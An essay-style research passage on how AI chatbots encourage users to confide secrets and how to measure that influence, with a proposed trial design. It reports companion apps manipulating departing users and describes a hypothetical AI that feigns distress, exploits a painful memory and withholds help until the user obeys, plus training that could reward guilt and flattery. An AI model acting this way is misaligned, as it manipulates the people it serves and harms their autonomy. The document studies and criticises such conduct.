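Some companion apps do the opposite. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 brief chats with a language model posing as the user, and sent a farewell at the end of each chat. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of farewells, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

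The tactics included telling users they were leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, and claiming to need them. In a role-play, a character might grab the user's arm. De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and were told to say goodbye. People sent an average of 3.6 further messages after the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell.

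People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment: the hint made them curious, the more forceful messages made some angry enough to argue, and many were being polite. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The hint also kept people longer than pleading or the imaginary grab did, so the most forceful tactic is not necessarily the most effective. In a further experiment, pleading and the grab made people significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app or complain about it, but the hint did not. A company that relied on complaints to detect these tactics would therefore miss the one that worked best.

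A few extra minutes in an experiment are a minor harm. The same techniques could also keep people from their friends, though the study didn't test whether apps do this. Suppose a user says she is going to call her sister to talk about her own drinking, and the app replies, "I just thought of something important about you." She may stay for another hour and miss the chance to call before her sister goes to sleep.

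An AI that wants a user to call her sister could manipulate her even with good intentions. It might hint that her sister has probably already guessed what she is hiding, so that she calls out of curiosity. This is trickery if the AI has no reason to think her sister has guessed.

### Two conversations

Imagine a woman who lost her job ten weeks ago and still leaves home every morning in her work clothes. She asks an AI for help with job applications and mentions that her husband doesn't know.

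In the first conversation, the AI asks whether anyone else knows, and she says no. When it asks what would be hard about telling her husband, she says he would get over the lost job, but not ten weeks of lying. "He might be very hurt, and I can't predict how he'd react," the AI answers. "It will also be eleven weeks next Monday. We could work out a first sentence together, or get on with the applications." She chooses the applications, and the AI helps with them and doesn't mention her husband again that evening.

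In the second conversation, the AI says it feels terrible about keeping this from her husband. It assures her that couples always get through this kind of thing. When she hesitates, it reminds her that her mother used to call her a liar, and asks whether she wants to prove her mother right. She asks to go back to the applications, and it says they can do that once she has told him.

The second AI fails under every account except perhaps the first. It feigns distress and makes a false promise about couples. It brings up her mother's insult because the insult hurts, without telling her why, and it will help her only if she obeys. She might still tell her husband that night, and he might forgive her. But if he walks out, she will have taken the risk because of a promise the AI had no grounds to make.

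The first AI isn't neutral either, because "eleven weeks next Monday" is an argument for telling him soon. But it is true, its purpose is obvious, and it comes with an honest warning and another option she can take without losing anything. However, the first AI didn't ask the important question of whether she is afraid of her husband. If he is violent, its encouragement could endanger her without being manipulative.

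## How could the effect of such encouragement be measured?

The best way would be to randomly assign willing users to different kinds of encouragement, then ask them over the following month whether they told anyone and how it went. Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The closest studies tested messages urging people in crisis to contact a helpline, and they show how easy it is to measure the wrong thing.

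### Why counting referrals is not enough

A suggestion to tell someone helps only through a series of steps, any of which can fail: the AI offers the suggestion, the user considers it and tells someone, that person reacts, and the user ends up better or worse off.

Suppose an AI suggests to 1,000 users that they confide in someone. Of these, 400 seriously consider it and 100 do it, of whom 80 get a kind response and 20 a hostile one. A company that counted referrals would report 1,000 successes, while one that counted people who confided in someone would report 100, including the 20 who may regret it.

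Audits of chatbots, such as the one by Nepal and colleagues, cover only the start of this chain, because a simulated user can't call for help. Many real people who are encouraged to call don't do it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, describes an American study in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers referred by a national helpline went on to use mental health care, even though all of them had already been willing to call someone.

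Following advice doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. But their well-being had improved no more than the hobby group's.

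Users' mood after a conversation is also a poor guide. In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI designed to seek a relationship with users left them in a better mood after conversations than an AI designed to avoid one, but brought no lasting improvement in their well-being.

### Attitudes change more easily than behaviour

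Researchers have long tried to get people with mental health problems to seek help, mostly by teaching them about mental illness, reducing stigma or building motivation. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of interventions to promote help-seeking for mental health problems*, pooled 98 studies of such programmes, with 69,208 participants. The programmes got more people to seek professional help, but only among those who had mental health problems or were at risk of them. There was no evidence that they led people to seek more informal help, such as talking to friends or relatives.

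That result should worry anyone who wants an AI to encourage confiding, because most secrets are better taken to a friend or a spouse before a professional. A few findings are more hopeful. *Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Stigma in Young People*, a later meta-analysis, includes one study in which the odds of seeking informal help were 2.24 times as high after a programme against stigma.

Other reviews show more clearly that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) reviewed the early trials in *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions*. Bora, Biswal and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors*, summarise this earlier work as finding that mental health education improved attitudes (*d* between 0.12 and 0.53) but had practically no effect on behaviour (−0.01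 and 0.02). In their own review of 54 newer trials, programmes significantly improved attitudes in 10 of the 12 studies that targeted them, intentions in 19 of 26, and behaviour in 16 of 29.

Some of this gap may come from how researchers measure attitudes and behaviour. It takes more people to detect a change in a yes-or-no behaviour than in an attitude score, so a trial of the same size will miss more real effects on behaviour. People who have just watched a video about seeking help also know what the researchers hope to hear, and may answer accordingly.

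But many people who intend to seek help don't do it. Bora and colleagues argue that the programmes that changed behaviour made the next step easy. In one Indian trial, a counsellor spoke to school classes and pupils could then ask to see a counsellor at school, and referrals rose greatly. An AI can't provide someone sympathetic nearby, so it might change intentions more than behaviour.

### Two trials with people in crisis

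The closest trial took place on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or abuse. Everyone saw a list of crisis services, and Koko's bot also asked about half of the users how likely they were to use the services. Anyone who didn't answer "very likely" could choose what was putting them off and read a short response to that concern. For example, a user who feared that the police would come could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

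Only 21.8% of the people the bot asked said they were very likely to use the services. At the follow-up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the group that got the extra messages said they had used a service, compared with 39.8% of the other group.

The result is encouraging for something so brief, but only 41.3% of people answered the follow-up. If none of those who didn't answer used a service, the true rates were 20.5% and 16.1%. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko.

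The answers may be unreliable. Some users said at the start that the system had flagged them by mistake and they were not in crisis. Of the users in this group who answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues think that some of them had been hiding a real crisis. Some may instead have said yes to "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" after only opening a link.

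A similar trial in the Netherlands found no effect on behaviour. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024), studied 1,222 people who had taken an anonymous self-test on the helpline's website. All had severe suicidal thoughts and were not inclined to contact the helpline. Each participant chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, which included quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice.

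Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. But the tailored message made people rate themselves as slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Measuring only intentions would have made the message look successful.

One difference between the trials could explain why only the first seemed to change behaviour. On Koko, the bot asked only one group about using the services and what was putting them off, whereas in the Dutch trial both groups answered a question about what was putting them off. Perhaps the question helps people more than the information that follows it, a possibility Jaroszewski and colleagues also raise.

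The Dutch figures fit this idea. About a third of both groups clicked the link, while fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. But the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", which may have had the same effect. Testing this would require a trial in which one group gets only a question.

Neither trial measured how the helpline treated people or how they were doing a month later. A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether people confide in friends. People whose AI had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report that they then contacted someone they trusted. But an AI may suggest this more often to people who have mentioned a good friend, and those people would be more likely to call a friend anyway.

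### A proposed trial

The study proposed here would recruit adult volunteers who have told an AI something that few or no people know. Researchers could find them by asking users whether they have done this, without searching through chats.

The trial should exclude people in immediate danger and people who fear violence at home, because they need the best available help rather than a randomly chosen reply. Its results would therefore not apply to them. If a participant became suicidal during the trial, the AI would respond to the danger whichever group they were in.

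| Group | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| No mention | Listens and helps, but doesn't bring up telling anyone |
| One open question | Asks once, "Is there anyone you would want to know about this?" |
| Decision aid | Goes through the reasons for and against telling, whom to tell and how much to say |
| Repeated advice | Recommends telling someone, and repeats this in up to three later conversations unless the user asks it to stop |

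Comparing the open question with no mention would show whether just raising the subject changes anything. If the decision aid left people more at ease with their choice than the question did, the extra time it takes would be worthwhile even if no more of them told anyone. Repeated advice might well lead the most people to tell someone, but the trial would also show how many of them regretted doing so.

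Researchers would contact participants after one week and again after four.

| Outcome | What researchers would ask | When |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Have you told anyone new, and how much? | 1 and 4 weeks |
| The listener's reaction | How did that person react, at first and since? | 1 and 4 weeks |
| Regret | Do you regret telling, or not telling? | 1 and 4 weeks |
| Decisional conflict | How uncertain or dissatisfied do you feel about your choice? | Start, 1 and 4 weeks |
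| Well-being | A standard questionnaire | Start, 1 and 4 weeks |
| Continued use | How often do you confide in the AI, and would you rather confide in a person? | Start, 1 and 4 weeks |

Two follow-ups are better than one because reactions change. A husband who shouts on the first evening may be helping with the debt by the end of the month, and a friend who was kind at first may have told many of their coworkers by then.

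Continued use is hard to interpret on its own. Someone may stop using the AI because they now talk to their sister, or because the AI kept nagging them. Asking people whom they would rather turn to would help, as researchers did in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In that three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with a flattering AI and others with a neutral one. At the end, people in the flattering group preferred advice from friends and family over advice from AI by a smaller margin than those in the neutral group. The experiment also had a group that used no AI. Adding such a group to the proposed trial could show whether confiding in an AI makes people less likely to tell a person in the first place.

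The follow-up could itself prompt people to tell someone. If researchers ask a man in the "no mention" group after a week whether he has told his wife, they have mentioned telling her. To measure this effect, they could wait until four weeks to contact a random half of each group.

Consent raises a similar problem. If researchers tell participants that the trial is about getting people to share secrets, everyone will start thinking about sharing theirs. The information sheet could instead describe the trial as a comparison of ways an AI responds to personal subjects, and warn that some of these responses may affect what participants tell other people. Researchers would explain the rest at the end and let participants withdraw their answers.

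### How many people would it take?

Suppose 20% of people in the "no mention" group tell someone within four weeks, and the open question would raise the rate to 25%. The 20% is a guess, but in the study by Ajmani and colleagues, 18% of people talked to a friend, relative or other peer after turning to AI in a crisis.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

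(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. With rates of 20% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group. Four groups would need about 4,360 people in total.

All of those people have to answer the final questions. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, and at that rate the trial would have to recruit about 4,600 people. At Koko's rate of 41.3%, it would need about 10,600, and the people who answered might differ from those who didn't.

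A larger effect would take far fewer people to detect. If the question raised the rate from 20% to 30%, about 290 people per group would be enough. Comparing each of the three kinds of encouragement with no mention would give researchers three chances of a false positive, which they could correct for by dividing the 5% false-positive threshold among the comparisons. With that correction, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,455 people per group.

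### An average that hides harm

Even a large trial could show that encouragement helps on average without revealing that it hurts some people. Suppose 1,000 people get no mention and 1,000 get the open question. In both groups, four in five of those who tell someone are met with kindness and gain two points on a ten-point scale of well-being. The rest are met with hostility and lose four points, while the scores of people who tell no one stay the same.

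| | No mention | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Told someone | 200 | 250 |
| Met with kindness | 160 | 200 |
| Met with hostility | 40 | 50 |
| Total change in well-being | +160 | +200 |
| Average change per person | +0.16 | +0.20 |

The question raises average well-being by 0.04 points, so a company could truthfully report that it helped. But ten more people have met with hostility, perhaps including one whose parents threw her out, and each of the ten has lost four points.

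The average could also easily turn negative. The 50 people who tell someone only because the AI asked may have more hostile families than the 200 who would have told anyway, since people with kind families have less reason to keep quiet. If 20 of those 50 met hostility instead of 10, the AI's question would lower total well-being by 20 points.

A trial large enough to detect an increase in how many people tell someone would probably still be too small to detect an increase in hostile reactions. In the table, hostile reactions rise from 4% to 5% of everyone in the group, and detecting that reliably would take about 6,700 people per group. Researchers should therefore also ask people at the start how they expect the listener to react, and report results separately for those who expect the worst reactions. An independent committee could watch for serious harm and end the trial for any group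 that was doing badly.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm of this kind by counting people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened or had crossed a threshold for clinical concern. About 6% to 8% of people got worse on these measures, whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. This result is more reassuring than an average alone, but probably few participants had revealed a dangerous secret on the AI's advice.

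### Does the effect survive when users know about it?

If encouragement works only when people don't notice it, it probably works by bypassing their judgement. Researchers have tested this with nudges, mostly defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person chooses something else.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. Some people's forms came with the options that favour comfort already ticked, and other people's came with the options that prolong life ticked. Some people learned about these defaults beforehand, while others learned about them after completing the form and then filled in another with nothing ticked.

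| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort with the comfort default | Chose comfort with the life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | About 17 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | About 10 points |
| Told afterwards and asked to choose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default still had an effect when people knew about it, though the effect seems to have been smaller. When people were warned, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five treatments on the form, as well as for the average of all five. Most participants were well educated, and their choices did not affect their actual care.

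Later studies are more favourable to openness. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that telling people about a nudge made it more effective on average. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, ran an experiment with online defaults and also found that people complied more when whoever set the default disclosed it voluntarily, which may be because they trusted someone who didn't have to tell them.

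But 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues pooled concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place in a laboratory or online. The advantage of openness also disappeared when they looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. These results don't show what happens when an AI encourages a user to reveal an affair, a case where the user has much more reason to object.

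The proposed trial could test this by having the AI tell half of the people it encourages, "I'm raising this because my developers want me to encourage people to confide in someone they trust." If only 20% of the people who heard this told someone, compared with 25% of the others, the effect would depend on concealing the developers' aim. Detecting that difference would take about 1,090 people in each half, and detecting a fall to 22.5% would take about 4,500 in each.

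Passing this test doesn't prove that the encouragement is acceptable, because open pressure, such as refusing to help a man until he tells his wife, would also pass if it worked.

### Do users endorse it afterwards?

Another test is to ask people whether they are glad the AI encouraged them. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) shows why this matters even when a nudge works. The researchers asked 1,518 British adults whether they consented to being nudged, and 29% refused. The researchers then nudged everyone anyway, with a default donation of £2 to a charity of their choice.

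People who had refused gave about as much as those who had agreed. But after learning what had happened, those who had refused were about 1.3 points more resentful on a scale from 0 to 10, and about 1.6 points less happy. Some of the difference in happiness may have existed beforehand, since the researchers measured happiness only at the end and less happy people may be less inclined to agree. Still, donations alone would not have shown that more than a quarter of people objected.

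If that many people resent a small donation to charity, some will surely resent being pushed to reveal a secret. A trial should report how many users object as well as how many approve. Researchers should also ask users twice, right after the conversation and four weeks later. By then, a woman whose brother hugged her will probably approve of the encouragement, and one whose brother stopped speaking to her probably won't, even if the AI treated them identically.

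### Does the AI accept a good reason not to tell?

In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the simulated user never gave a proper reason for refusing help. A better test of manipulation would vary the reason. One simulated user could say that her husband has hit her before, another could say that she wants to wait until after her exams, and a third could just say "no".

An AI that responds to reasons should immediately stop suggesting that the first woman tell her husband, and help her find someone safer. It should accept the exams as a reason to wait, unless waiting is dangerous. If it gives all three people the same reply, it isn't responding to their reasons, even if it backs down politely. Varadarajan and colleagues similarly want developers to test AI systems that ask what makes human contact difficult and help the user choose a feasible next step.

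### Does influence grow with vulnerability?

The trial could also test whether encouragement has a larger effect on people who are lonely, depressed or very attached to the AI than on everyone else. If repeated advice raised the share who confided by 3 percentage points among most users but by 15 among the loneliest, the advice might be exploiting their loneliness, or lonely people might have more to gain from confiding. Asking participants whether they regretted confiding would help distinguish these explanations, because people who gave in to pressure should be more likely to wish they had kept quiet.

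Existing evidence is mixed on who is influenced most. In the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, younger people were more likely to follow the AI's advice. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow it, but even 62% of those with the most severe problems did. The Koko messages worked about equally well whatever the user's level of risk, but the trial was too small to detect much of a difference. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which defaults had more effect on people of lower socioeconomic status.

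### Training on the result

Once a company can measure how many users tell someone, it may be tempted to train its AI to raise that number. Suppose one version of an AI gets 25 out of 100 users to tell someone, and 2 of them regret it. Another version makes users feel guilty and gets 32 to tell someone, but 12 of them regret it. Training on the number who tell would favour the second version, even though only 20 of its users told someone and didn't regret it, compared with 23 for the first.

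Flattery might succeed in the same way. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI's advice after conversations in which it flattered them more. This doesn't prove that flattery works, because the analysis was exploratory and agreeable users may both attract flattery and follow advice. But if flattery does work, training an AI to get people to act could teach it to flatter them.

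Subtracting points for regret would help only if the people with regrets answered the follow-up, and someone whose confession ended a marriage may not want to hear from the AI again. It would be safer to use these outcomes only to check an AI, not to train it. It would also be safer not to try many versions and keep the one with the highest telling rate.

### Following up means keeping watch

Asking a woman four weeks later whether she has told her husband about an affair requires a record that she has something to tell him. The question could also expose her if it appears on her phone while he is holding it.

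More accurate measurement can reduce privacy. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that future studies use tracking technology such as cookies instead of relying on what people report. This could show whether someone opened a helpline's website, but it would also leave a record of a suicidal crisis, and it would miss conversations in person. The Dutch researchers collected no names or IP addresses, which protected participants but made it impossible to find out whether those who said they might call later did so.

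Researchers could avoid some of this by never learning the secrets. Each participant could think of one secret and give it a meaningless name, such as "the blue folder". Researchers would later ask whether they had told anyone about the blue folder. Participants could choose how researchers contact them, and the messages could look like those of any other survey. Without knowing the secrets, researchers could not tell whether encouragement works better for debts than for affairs unless participants chose to name a broad category.

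### Who asks the question

People may also answer the follow-up differently depending on whether a human or a machine asks, just as they tell machines things they hide from people. A man who has still told nobody may be embarrassed to admit it to a researcher. If the AI that encouraged him asks, he may falsely say that he has told someone, to avoid more advice.

This could make the advice appear to work when it has no effect. Suppose 20% of people actually tell someone in both the "no mention" and the "repeated advice" groups. If just one in sixteen of the people in the second group who told nobody says they told someone, that group's reported rate rises to 25%. The trial was designed to detect a difference of that size, and recruiting more people would only make the false result look more certain.

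Researchers could randomly assign people in every group to answer questions on a plain web form, from the AI or from a human interviewer. If repeated advice seemed to raise telling by five points when the AI asked but by only one point on the form, most of the apparent effect would probably come from people being polite to the AI. The form should be the main measure, since people tend to admit more when nobody seems to be listening.

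Even with the form, researchers can't tell whether people are telling the truth. Kreuter and her colleagues could check graduates' answers against university records, but there is no record of whether a man told his sister about his drinking. Researchers could ask the sister, but if he hadn't told her, their question might reveal it.
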